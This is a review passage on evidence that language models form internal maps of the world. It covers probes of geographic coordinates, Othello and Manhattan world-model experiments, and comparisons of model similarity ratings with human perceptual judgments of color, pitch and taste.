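The idea that text contains geographic information is older than today's language models. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) applied latent semantic analysis to samples of 3 to 5 million words from each of three American newspapers. This early method counts which words occur in which paragraphs and compresses the counts into a vector of 300 numbers for each word. They then arranged the names of 50 large US cities on a plane so that cities with similar vectors lay close together, and compared the plane's two axes with true longitude and latitude.

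The correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.61 for longitude and from 0.32 to 0.44 for latitude. Even the best map therefore explains only 37% of the variation in longitude (0.61 squared). But unlike a probe, this method never uses the true coordinates, so the map's geometry must come from the text. Louwerse and Zwaan note that this also leaves the axes unlabeled, so north and south could be swapped.

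Newspaper stories often open with the name of a city and its state, which could by itself make cities in the same state look similar. To check this, the two researchers repeated the analysis on a trillion words of web text, counting only cases where two city names appeared within five words of each other. The correlations were 0.36 and 0.32. They also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the 50 cities on a blank sheet. The students' average map was far more accurate than the map from any newspaper, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.83.

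In *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022) labeled the axes with direction words. They used fastText vectors for 25 European capitals in eight languages. Without any fitting, they calculated a city's text-based latitude as the similarity of its vector to the vector for "north" minus its similarity to the vector for "south", and calculated text-based longitude in the same way with "east" and "west". Capitals farther north tended to have higher text-based latitudes, but true latitude explained only 24% of the variation in text-based latitude, and true longitude explained only 10% of the variation in text-based longitude.

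The team then compared these distorted maps with the way people think about places. They showed 43 Italian students pairs of Italian cities and asked which was farther north. True differences in latitude better predicted whether the students were right, but text-based differences better predicted how quickly they answered. A second experiment, in which 41 students matched city names to a dot on a map, gave the same pattern. Gatti and colleagues infer that people build their mental maps partly from language. But the effects are small. In the first experiment, text-based differences explained 7% of the variation in response times and true differences explained 5%. In the second, the two were nearly tied. The students had also seen maps of Italy all their lives, so the experiments can't show what they would have learned from language alone.

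Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, apply a similar idea to the text-embedding models that OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI sell. They choose a few example pairs from opposite ends of a scale, subtract one item's vector from the other's to get an axis, and rank everything else along it. They report that this recovers meaningful chronological and geographic order. It is uncertain whether these models are text-only, so the result mainly shows that the method works without access to a model's internals.

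*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) was the first large comparison of static vectors with neural language models. It fitted probes to text-only models to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. Word2vec's static vectors did about as well as BERT and better than RoBERTa and GPT-2. Average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometers, which is good enough to find the right continent but little more. Larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than smaller ones, so model size may have limited accuracy.

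### The Llama-2 maps

Gurnee and Tegmark tested models up to 200 times larger. Their three datasets covered 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The world and United States sets are mostly cities, counties, lakes and well-known buildings, while the New York set is mostly schools, churches, bridges and housing projects. They fitted a separate probe for each set.

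| Model | World (R²) | United States (R²) | New York City (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.36 |

The low scores for New York didn't surprise the researchers, since few people write about where individual schools are. But the largest model also improved most over the smaller ones on New York, so they expect that still larger models could form detailed maps of single cities.

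Probe scores rise steadily through the first half of a model's layers and then level off, so the model builds up location information as it processes a place's name. A more flexible, nonlinear probe did barely better on places worldwide (0.93 against 0.91) and worse on places in New York. Scores were almost the same whether the prompt asked for the place's location or contained only its name, as if the model retrieved the location either way. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. Probes also worked, though less well, on kinds of places missing from the fitting data, so cities and lakes are unlikely to have entirely separate codes for latitude.

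The pair had also tested the probe on countries left out of its training, and they repeated this test with American states and New York's boroughs. In the largest model, the error (0.5 for random guessing) rose from 0.12 to 0.19 when a place's state was left out, and from 0.26 to 0.43 when its borough was. The probe can therefore still recover much of the map of the United States, but hardly any of the map of New York, where it must have relied mostly on which borough a place belongs to.

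Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture, but did not test, that the model itself represents locations using a mesh of reference points rather than a list of labels or a pair of coordinates. The points would exist at several scales, such as continents, countries and cities, and each place would be represented as a blend of the nearest points at every scale. On this view, a bigger model has more reference points and locates more names correctly among them.

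### The same probes on static word vectors

Barenholtz used the same places and the same train-test split, but replaced Llama-2's activations with static word vectors, averaging the vectors of the words in each place name. Probes trained on GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors had R² scores between 0.50 and 0.59, so a probe can account for about half of the variation in coordinates without any language model.

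Averaging word vectors gives "Memphis" the same vector whether it means the city in Tennessee or the one in ancient Egypt. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own static vector, computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles linked with it. The table covers the places that have such a vector. Pythia, like Llama-2, is a text-only model.

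| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Order within countries (correlation for latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.12 / 0.08 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
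| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

The article vectors match Pythia on R², but their median error is twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so Pythia must be closer on most places and further off on the rest. The comparison also favors the article vectors, because each is already matched to the right place, whereas a language model has to infer the place from its name, and because the list of places comes from Wikipedia.

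In the most informative baseline, Barenholtz used no vectors and assigned every place the average coordinates of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark had warned that a probe could produce this kind of map from country labels. The baseline scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the language models. A score of 0.91 therefore doesn't require knowing where places lie within their countries. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for that place's country, the scores rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

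Llama-2's activations contain some information about how places are arranged within countries, but the usual probe underestimates it because a probe fitted to the whole world mostly learns to tell countries apart. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to what was left. Within countries, its predictions correlated with the true coordinates at 0.55 and 0.53. These correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39 when Barenholtz also removed what static word vectors could predict. So most of this finer structure is not in the static word vectors, at least not in a form that a linear map can find.

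When a whole continent was missing from the fitting data, every representation had an R² below zero, which is worse than guessing the average location. With the Americas left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 153 degrees. The Americas lie outside the range of longitudes on the other continents, so the probe had to extrapolate, which weakens this result as evidence against a map. If the model's map is a curved sheet, as the theory of word statistics predicts, a linear probe fitted to one part of it will be inaccurate on another part even if the map is accurate.

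Gurnee and Tegmark took their results as evidence that models learn more than a large collection of superficial statistics. The control refutes this inference, because accurate probes on held-out places can't show that models have learned more when static vectors support much of the same decoding. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack a map, and did not test any model larger than Llama-2's smallest version. The success of static vectors supports the idea that text conveys the layout of the world, since they also come from text alone.

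### Whether models use their maps

A static vector doesn't compute anything, so this control can't account for evidence that a model uses its map. There is little such evidence for geography. Gurnee and Tegmark steered the model's answers by adjusting a time neuron, but they only set the location neurons to zero and checked which predictions got worse the most. For one neuron, these were mainly climate classifications and temperatures. For another, they included the word "Europe" in a description of Mount Etna as one of the region's tallest active volcanoes. The neurons evidently matter for writing about places, but this doesn't show that the model treats their values as positions.

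*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a more direct experiment. Researchers used a probe to predict a city's activations from its true coordinates, then pushed the actual activations toward or away from that prediction. Pushing them away made the model much worse at naming the city's country, and pushing them closer helped slightly, so the directions the probe found do affect the model's answers. But naming a country requires only a country label, which the push may have damaged. A more demanding test would move Tokyo's activations to Cairo's position and check whether the model's answers about distances, neighbors and climate all changed to match.

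Other recent decoding studies also do not show that the model uses the information a probe recovers. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), for example, a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out Manhattan intersections from a transformer's internal features with an R² of 0.988, but the paper does not show that the network uses these coordinates. The same probe scored 0.534 on a network with random weights, which again shows how much a probe can recover from a model that has learned nothing.

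*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) applies such probes to models that had extra training in predicting coordinates from descriptions of places. The probes were most precise on these models' later layers, whereas in Llama-2 precision leveled off about halfway through the layers. We would expect this difference in models trained to output coordinates, so it is little evidence of what models learn from ordinary text.

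*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) studies spatial relations between objects rather than geography. In Llama-3.2-3B, a text-only model, probes could identify whether a sentence placed one object above, below, left or right of another. Since the sentence states the relation, a probe could succeed by detecting the word "above", even if the model did not represent the scene.

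## Experiments in which the described world is controlled

Web text includes tables of coordinates, so it is uncertain how a model trained on it acquired its map. An experimenter who invents a world and writes all the text about it can leave coordinates out. If the model's activations still contain the layout, the model must have inferred it from the relations that the text does give. The experimenter can also test the model on pairs of places that no sentence mentioned together.

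### A simulated city

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, placed 1,024 locations at random in a square city 100 kilometers wide. They gave the locations arbitrary labels, so the model could not already know where they were. They then further trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small text-only model, on sentences that give the distance and compass bearing from one location to another. These sentences are more exact than "the bank is east of the park". They are local only in that each concerns two locations, which may lie at opposite ends of the city.

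The training sentences covered 80% of all pairs, and the remaining pairs served as the test. To answer correctly, the model has to combine statements. For example, if the school is 1.4 km southeast of home and the zoo is 1.4 km northwest of home, then the zoo is 2.8 km northwest of the school. On unseen pairs, the average error was 0.11% for distances and 0.79% for bearings. When the training sentences covered only 40% of the pairs, the errors rose to 2.63% and 5.36%. One distance and one bearing fix a place relative to another, so 1,023 well-chosen sentences would determine the whole map. Even at 40% coverage, the model was trained on about 200 times that many.

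The activations matched the layout closely. A nonlinear probe located held-out places with an average error of 1.2 km, compared with 39 km before the model had trained on the city. Without fitting a probe, Xia and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.91 between distances in the places' activations and distances on the map. Near and far places occur together equally often in this text, so counts of which places occur together don't explain the match. Counts of other words could still contribute, since the sentences about a place on the eastern edge contain mostly westward bearings. Static word vectors computed from the same sentences would show how much of the map comes from such counts.

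In one variant of the experiment, the team trained another copy of the model on questions and answers, scoring only its predictions of the answers. Its errors on unseen pairs were even smaller, at 0.003% and 0.025%, but the probe now missed by 23 km on average and the rank correlation fell to 0.07. Xia and colleagues infer that a model can predict relations between places without representing the individual places in a well-structured way. However, they probed only the last layer, so an earlier layer may have contained the map.

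In a second stage, the model trained on written directions along named roads, some faster than others. The training routes connected 200 of the places only with the other 824, never with each other, and the test asked for the best route between two of the 200. The model gave the best route in 84% of cases. When the team left the 200 places out of the training routes altogether, the model never gave the best route. But its routes began on average only 5 km from the correct starting point, compared with 49 km for a model that had skipped the first stage. The model trained in both stages had evidently carried over some of the layout it learned from distances and bearings.

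The model handled disruptions badly. The researchers changed one step in routes that it had planned correctly, as if the driver had taken a wrong turn. When they substituted a different road, the model chose a valid next road only 12% of the time, and its routes ended an average of 27 km from the destination. It recovered better at points where many training routes had turned, and Xia and colleagues think this suggests that its knowledge of the road network is fragmented. A probe could still estimate the model's position along a route to within about 3 km, but that may not be precise enough to choose the next turn, because roads in this city are 1 km apart.

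### Learning new directions and colors from a few examples

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether the text-only models GPT-2 and GPT-3 can connect all their words for directions or colors to a space after seeing only a few examples. They put the examples in the prompt and didn't train the models further. For directions, each example was a grid of zeros containing a single 1, followed by a word for the position of the 1, so a 1 in the top right corner was "northeast". The prompt might show north, east and northeast, and the model would be tested on south, west and southwest. For colors, each example paired a color's name with its amounts of red, green and blue. The prompt included six basic colors and 57 others from one region of the color space, such as shades of red, and the test used colors from elsewhere in the space.

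Web text contains many color codes, so a model might answer correctly from memory. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick rotated the worlds. After a quarter turn, "north" labels a 1 on the eastern side and "east" labels a 1 on the southern side. The rotation makes memorized labels wrong but preserves the relations between the words. In a third kind of world, they assigned the labels at random, which leaves nothing to infer. The table shows the share of correct answers for words missing from the prompt.

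| Model and domain | Original world | Rotated worlds | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), compass directions | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion), colors | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), colors | 23% | 21% | 11% |

GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated worlds as in the original one, so it was using the relations between the words. The largest GPT-2 model did no better than random guessing among the eight directions, which would score 13%. GPT-3 is more than 100 times larger, and the study includes no model between the two sizes, so it can't show at what scale the ability appears.

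GPT-3's first answer was wrong for 70% of the new directions, although the correct word was among its three most probable answers 60% of the time. The color scoring was somewhat lenient, because "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", but many wrong answers were close to the right color. GPT-3's answers were on average 96 units from the right color on the scale of color codes, compared with 175 for a color picked at random from the list.

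Because the grids and color codes are text, the experiment shows that GPT-3 can map familiar words onto a new code with the same structure, but not that it could map them onto images. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge this, and doubt that numbers written as text could represent more complex visual inputs in enough detail.

### Othello

The clearest evidence that a network uses its representation of a world comes from experiments with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. The legal moves therefore depend on the colors of discs all over the board, which change with every move.

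In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-2-type network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or D6. The network wasn't given the board, the rules or any information about which squares are neighbors. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memory can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team retrained the network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

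A nonlinear probe classified squares as empty, black or white with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its activations partway through the computation until the probe's output matched a board with one disc flipped. They then let the computation continue and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

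The edit worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce, cutting errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned responses to these boards in training, so it must compute legal moves from its representation of the board.

Linear probes had failed in this study, with errors of more than 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traced these errors to the categories the probes used. The same network predicts both players' moves, so it represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. With the categories "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for the colors. Adding one fixed vector at each layer was now enough to flip a disc in the network's representation, and this worked slightly better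 than the earlier method. A poor probe score can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong description of the world.

The network's internal board only partly explains its play. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. The network may have a shortcut for late positions, in which a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed the late moves in the expected way, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

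In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven kinds of language model, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 games, models with no earlier language training had error rates of 36% to 74%. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, and the same models failed 3% to 6% of the time even with all the data.

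Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, without specifying which activations belonged to the same position. The aligned activations had cosine similarities between 73% and 97%. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a learned board than probes provide, but it is probably weaker, because the method compares the models with each other and not with the board. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. Models can evidently be similar without having learned the game well, so the editing experiments remain the better evidence.

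### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a network can produce legal moves and accurate probes even if its map is incoherent. They trained networks from scratch on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as N or SW. One network trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third on random walks. The first found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, and nearly every turn the three networks predicted was legal.

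A legal next move is weak evidence of a map, as a variant of the game Connect Four illustrates. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random knows nothing about the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full. Its ignorance would show only over a long series of moves. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two different situations some series of moves is legal in one and illegal in the other. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea:

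- **Compression:** Two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination, leave the taxi in the same situation. The network should therefore accept the same continuations after both, where accepting means giving every turn a probability above 1%. A pair scores 1 if it does and 0 if it accepts some continuation after only one of the routes.
- **Distinction:** Two routes that lead to different situations should have different continuations. Recall is the share of the true differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

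They also tested detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Position decoded by a probe | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

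The networks trained on shortest routes fail almost completely after a few detours, even though a probe can usually recover their current position. The one trained on random routes does much better, but it still treats half of the matching pairs as different situations.

Vafa and colleagues drew the maps implied by the networks' routes by keeping the real intersections and adding a new street whenever a route required one. Even the map from the network trained on random routes contained streets that ran east but were labeled northwest, and others that would have to pass over neighboring streets. When the team inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors would not explain the network's map.

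### A correct map that the network sometimes misuses

*World Modeling in Transformers*, a 2026 reply, found an accurate map inside the network trained on random routes. The researchers identified a direction in the activations for almost every intersection. They then tried the kind of edit that had worked in Othello. When the taxi was one move from its goal, they changed the encoded position to another intersection, from which a different move would reach the goal. The network produced the move that suited the new position in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% when the edits used random intersections. The network also encodes the direction of the goal. When the researchers removed this information, the network still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations.

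On this account, the network has a good map but makes illegal moves when it mistakes its position on it. The directions representing more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the activations, so they overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its goal, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can exceed it. The network then makes a move that would be legal at that other intersection. Such positions made up 0.1% of those in training but 5.4% of those in the test. Intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions, so many of these confusions don't lead to illegal moves.

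The researchers tested this explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success under heavy detours from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports the explanation, but much of the failure on detours and compression remained.

The defense also applies only to the network trained on random routes. The same method could reliably identify 99.6% of the intersections in that network, but just 13% and 17% in the two trained on shortest routes, so the original conclusion still holds for those two. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied their tests to the networks from the original Othello study. The network trained on random games did well and the one trained on championship games did poorly, although the two had scored about equally on earlier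 tests.

The training method matters as well. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network to predict its own next internal state in addition to the next token. On the random Manhattan routes, this produced a visibly more consistent map. In the comparison by *World Modeling in Transformers*, the change increased the share of street connections a probe could recover from 82% to 95%, but success under detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

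### From artificial worlds to ordinary prose

These experiments show that a network can learn the structure of a world from sequences of symbols and use it to choose its outputs. This refutes the general claim that next-token prediction can produce only surface correlations. The experiments don't show how much structure a model learns from ordinary writing, which differs from the artificial data in important ways.

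The best maps came from training data that covered the world evenly, such as random games, random routes, or exact measurements between most pairs of places. Ordinary writing is more like championship games and shortest routes, because people write for a purpose and return to the same subjects. We therefore expect a model trained on it to map common cases accurately and others poorly. Prose is also vague and sometimes false, whereas every sentence about the simulated city was precise and true. But prose contains many indirect clues, such as the seasonal words that reveal the order of the months, and language models train on far more text than the models in these experiments did.

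The Othello and Manhattan networks were not trained on natural language, and Li and colleagues left open whether their findings extend to models that are. Pretraining on text doesn't seem to help a model learn such a world. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, models pretrained on ordinary text often learned Othello more slowly than models trained from scratch.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models seating puzzles in plain English, with three people, three seats and statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". Llama-3 70B, a text-only model, solved 98% of the puzzles whose statements fixed the whole arrangement. But its compression score was only 0.25, meaning that when two sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further statements were allowed. The Manhattan reply is a reason for caution here too, because a model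 can represent the arrangements correctly and still answer inconsistently if it fails to use them. Nobody in these studies looked inside the language models to check whether this had happened.

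## Comparing model ratings with human perceptual judgments

An alternative to probing a model's activations is to ask it the questions that psychologists have asked people, such as how similar two colors are, and correlate its answers with people's answers. A close match shows that the model can use what it has learned, at least to answer such questions.

### Sounds, colors and tastes

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, used this method for pitch, loudness, color, consonants, taste and the timbre of musical instruments. They described each pair of stimuli in text, for example as two frequencies or two hexadecimal color codes, and asked OpenAI's models to rate their similarity from 0 to 1. Every prompt also contained three pairs with their human ratings, so the model would answer with a number on the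 right scale. The team averaged ten ratings per pair.

For loudness and taste, the human data were not ratings but records of how often people mistook one stimulus for another. If $p_{xy}$ is the probability that people take $x$ for $y$, the similarity is

$$s_{xy} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{xy}\,p_{yx}}{p_{xx}\,p_{yy}}}.$$

If people recognize each of two flavors 80% of the time and mistake it for the other 20% of the time, the similarity is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

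GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are text-only, but GPT-4 is vision-trained. The study's main figures come from a mixture of the two kinds of model:

| Stimuli | Correlation with human judgments | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch (25 tones) | 0.92 | GPT-4 (vision-trained) |
| Loudness (8 tones) | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 (text-only) |
| Color (14 colors) | 0.84 | GPT-4 (vision-trained) |
| Consonants (16 recordings) | 0.57 | GPT-4 (vision-trained) |
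| Taste (10 flavors) | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 (text-only) |
| Timbre (12 instruments) | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 (text-only) |

GPT-4 scored 0.15 higher on color and 0.16 higher on pitch than the average of the two text-only models. The text-only averages were therefore about 0.69 for color and 0.76 for pitch. GPT-4's lead was about as large on consonants and taste as on color, although pictures should help most with color. Marjieh and colleagues therefore attribute the lead to better training on text rather than to images.

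GPT-4's low score for consonants, 0.57, is close to the best that the noisy human ratings allow. When the team split the human raters into two groups and compared them, the estimated reliability of the ratings was only 0.63 for consonants, compared with 0.95 for pitch. The team collected the ratings for these two datasets itself, so the models can't have memorized them. The other four datasets came from earlier publications.

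The study also recovered two well-known shapes, the pitch spiral and the color wheel. Western listeners hear notes an octave (12 semitones) apart as especially similar, so psychologists draw pitch as a spiral staircase that passes above the same note once per turn. In GPT-3's ratings, similarity fell as the distance between notes grew but jumped at 12 semitones. The team averaged the ratings of all pairs the same number of semitones apart and then applied multidimensional scaling, which arranges items so that similar ones lie close together. The result was a spiral with one turn per octave. The averaging guarantees a regular curve, because it imposes the translation symmetry that puts the months on a circle, but it can't produce the jump at the octave. The pitch spiral is therefore a text-only result, but the color wheel came from ratings of 23 colors by GPT-4, which is not a text-only model.

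GPT-3 could have learned about octaves from written music theory. When asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 correctly mentioned the octave for 10 of the 13 pairs in which one frequency was double the other, and used the word "articulation" in 78% of its explanations for consonants. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but these show that GPT-4 could draw on textbook acoustics and phonetics.

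### Arithmetic on color codes and frequencies

The three highest correlations were for pitch, loudness and color, which numbers can describe exactly, whereas consonants, flavors and instruments have only names. A model might therefore score well on the first three by calculating similarity from the numbers. This objection is strongest for loudness, because the eight tones differed only in level, from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels. A rule that similarity falls as the difference in decibels grows would probably do well.

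For color, Marjieh and colleagues replaced the hexadecimal codes with other descriptions and gave them to GPT-4:

| What GPT-4 received | Correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|
| Hexadecimal codes | 0.84 |
| The nearest color names, such as "azure" and "vivid gamboge" | 0.79 |
| Images of the two colors side by side | 0.77 |
| Words that people associated with each color | 0.53 |

The color names worked nearly as well as the codes, so GPT-4 doesn't need to do arithmetic on codes in the prompt, although it may recall the code for a name like "azure". The word associations, which came from 17 people who tagged the colors and rated each other's tags, were less informative than names but still contained a good deal of information about color similarity. The images were at a disadvantage because the team could collect only one rating per pair and gave no example ratings. None of these controls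 involved a text-only model, so they don't show what a model can learn from text alone.

The pitch control included text-only models. The original frequencies were those of standard musical notes, which a model could look up in a remembered table, so the team shifted them at random by 0.1 semitones. The correlations were 0.86 for GPT-3, 0.89 for GPT-3.5 and 0.95 for GPT-4, slightly higher than with the original frequencies. A remembered table is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but arithmetic still could. The shifts change the ratio of two frequencies by at most about 1.2%, so a model that divides one by the other would get nearly the same result.

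A color-naming test gives more direct evidence that codes matter. Marjieh and colleagues asked people and models to choose one of 15 names for each of the 330 Munsell chips, in English or Russian. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*), and both GPT-4 and text-only GPT-3.5 made a similar distinction when prompted in Russian. The team scored how closely two sets of names agreed in grouping the chips, with 0 for chance and 1 for identical groups. In English, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 against people and GPT-4 scored 0.59, compared with about 0.74 between two groups of people. GPT-4 named colors less well when the prompt gave CIELAB coordinates instead of hexadecimal codes, although its similarity ratings stayed about as good. The team thinks its naming depends heavily on hexadecimal codes because those codes are so common in web pages.

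Such codes can connect colors to much more than color names. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, point out that the code for a web page places exact colors next to the words on the page. They asked GPT-4 how strongly each of 70 concepts, including "carrot", "justice" and "far", goes with each of 71 colors. Its ratings correlated strongly with people's and were more accurate than estimates from earlier image-based systems. Web code would expose a text-only model to the same associations, but the GPT-4 result doesn't show how much such a model would learn from it.

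### Matching colors without labels

A model's color similarity ratings can correlate well with people's even if it confuses one red with another, as long as it rates all reds as similar to each other and different from all blues. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They removed the labels from the model's colors and tried to recover them from the similarities alone.

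Suppose people rate the difference between red and orange as 2, between red and blue as 6, and between orange and blue as 7. For three unlabeled colors, a model rates the difference between X and Y as 1, between X and Z as 5, and between Y and Z as 7. If X is red, Y is orange and Z is blue, the squared disagreements add up to 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Swapping red and orange raises the total to 6, and the other four assignments have much higher totals, so the method would choose the first assignment.

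With 93 colors there are far too many assignments to check one by one. The method instead searches for a table $\Gamma$, in which $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight of matching color $i$ in one system to color $k$ in the other, that minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}(D_{ij}-D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\Gamma_{jl}.$$

Here $D$ and $D'$ are the two systems' tables of differences. The labels are restored only at the end, to count how many colors the method matched correctly.

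The human data came from 426 people with typical color vision and 257 with red–green color blindness. The models received pairs of hexadecimal codes without example ratings. The table compares each system with the people who have typical color vision.

| System | Correlation | Colors matched, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (vision-trained) | 0.77 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-only) | 0.62 | 11 |
| Distance in CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 |
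| Distance between red, green and blue values | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red–green color blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

Random matching would get about one color right. GPT-4's score shows that similarities alone can identify nearly every color, which would be impossible if colors formed a perfectly regular ring. The score also makes it unlikely that GPT-4 produced its ratings by simple arithmetic on the codes, since neither formula reproduced the human structure in enough detail. GPT-4 could still have used a more complicated calculation.

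GPT-3.5 scored only six or seven colors better than the formulas. But the method generally matched its colors to similar ones, so its ratings contain the rough layout of human color space. A low score on this test also doesn't imply a lack of visual experience, because color-blind people, who see colors every day, scored even lower. We also can't credit GPT-4's much higher score to images, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and it matched slightly fewer colors when Kawakita and colleagues showed it patches of color instead of codes.

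### Ratings of 4,442 words

Sensorimotor norms are people's ratings of how strongly they experience a word's meaning through each sense and each part of the body. For example, people rate how much they experience "flower" by smelling. A high rating means that smell is important to the concept, but it doesn't describe what flowers smell like. The norms are therefore a less demanding test of perceptual knowledge than similarity ratings, but they cover a much larger vocabulary.

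Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The ratings covered six senses, including interoception (sensations from inside the body), and actions with five parts of the body. For comparison, they also covered seven properties the team calls non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word's meaning is. The models received nearly the same instructions as the human raters. But asking how strongly "you" experience a concept produced replies that the model had no body, so the team asked how strongly human beings experience it instead.

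People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues used the level of agreement between people as the benchmark. For each property, they correlated the ratings of pairs of people, then correlated each model's ratings with those of individual people. The table shows the number of properties on which a model's agreement with people was not reliably lower than people's agreement with each other.

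| Model | Non-sensorimotor (7 properties) | Senses (6) | Actions (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-only) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 (text-only) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (vision-trained) | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (vision-trained) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All four models | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

The two text-only models thus failed on every sense and every kind of action. Sample size can't explain the contrast with the non-sensorimotor properties. The team had 22,730 pairs of people for each of those properties but only 105 for each sense and 196 for each kind of action, and a smaller sample makes a shortfall harder to detect. GPT-4's six successes on senses and actions are therefore less certain than its seven on the other properties.

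### Images or better training

Xu and colleagues also argue that training on images brings models closer to people. For each of the 18 properties, they calculated how closely its human ratings tracked the human ratings for vision. The strength of this relation explained 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM.

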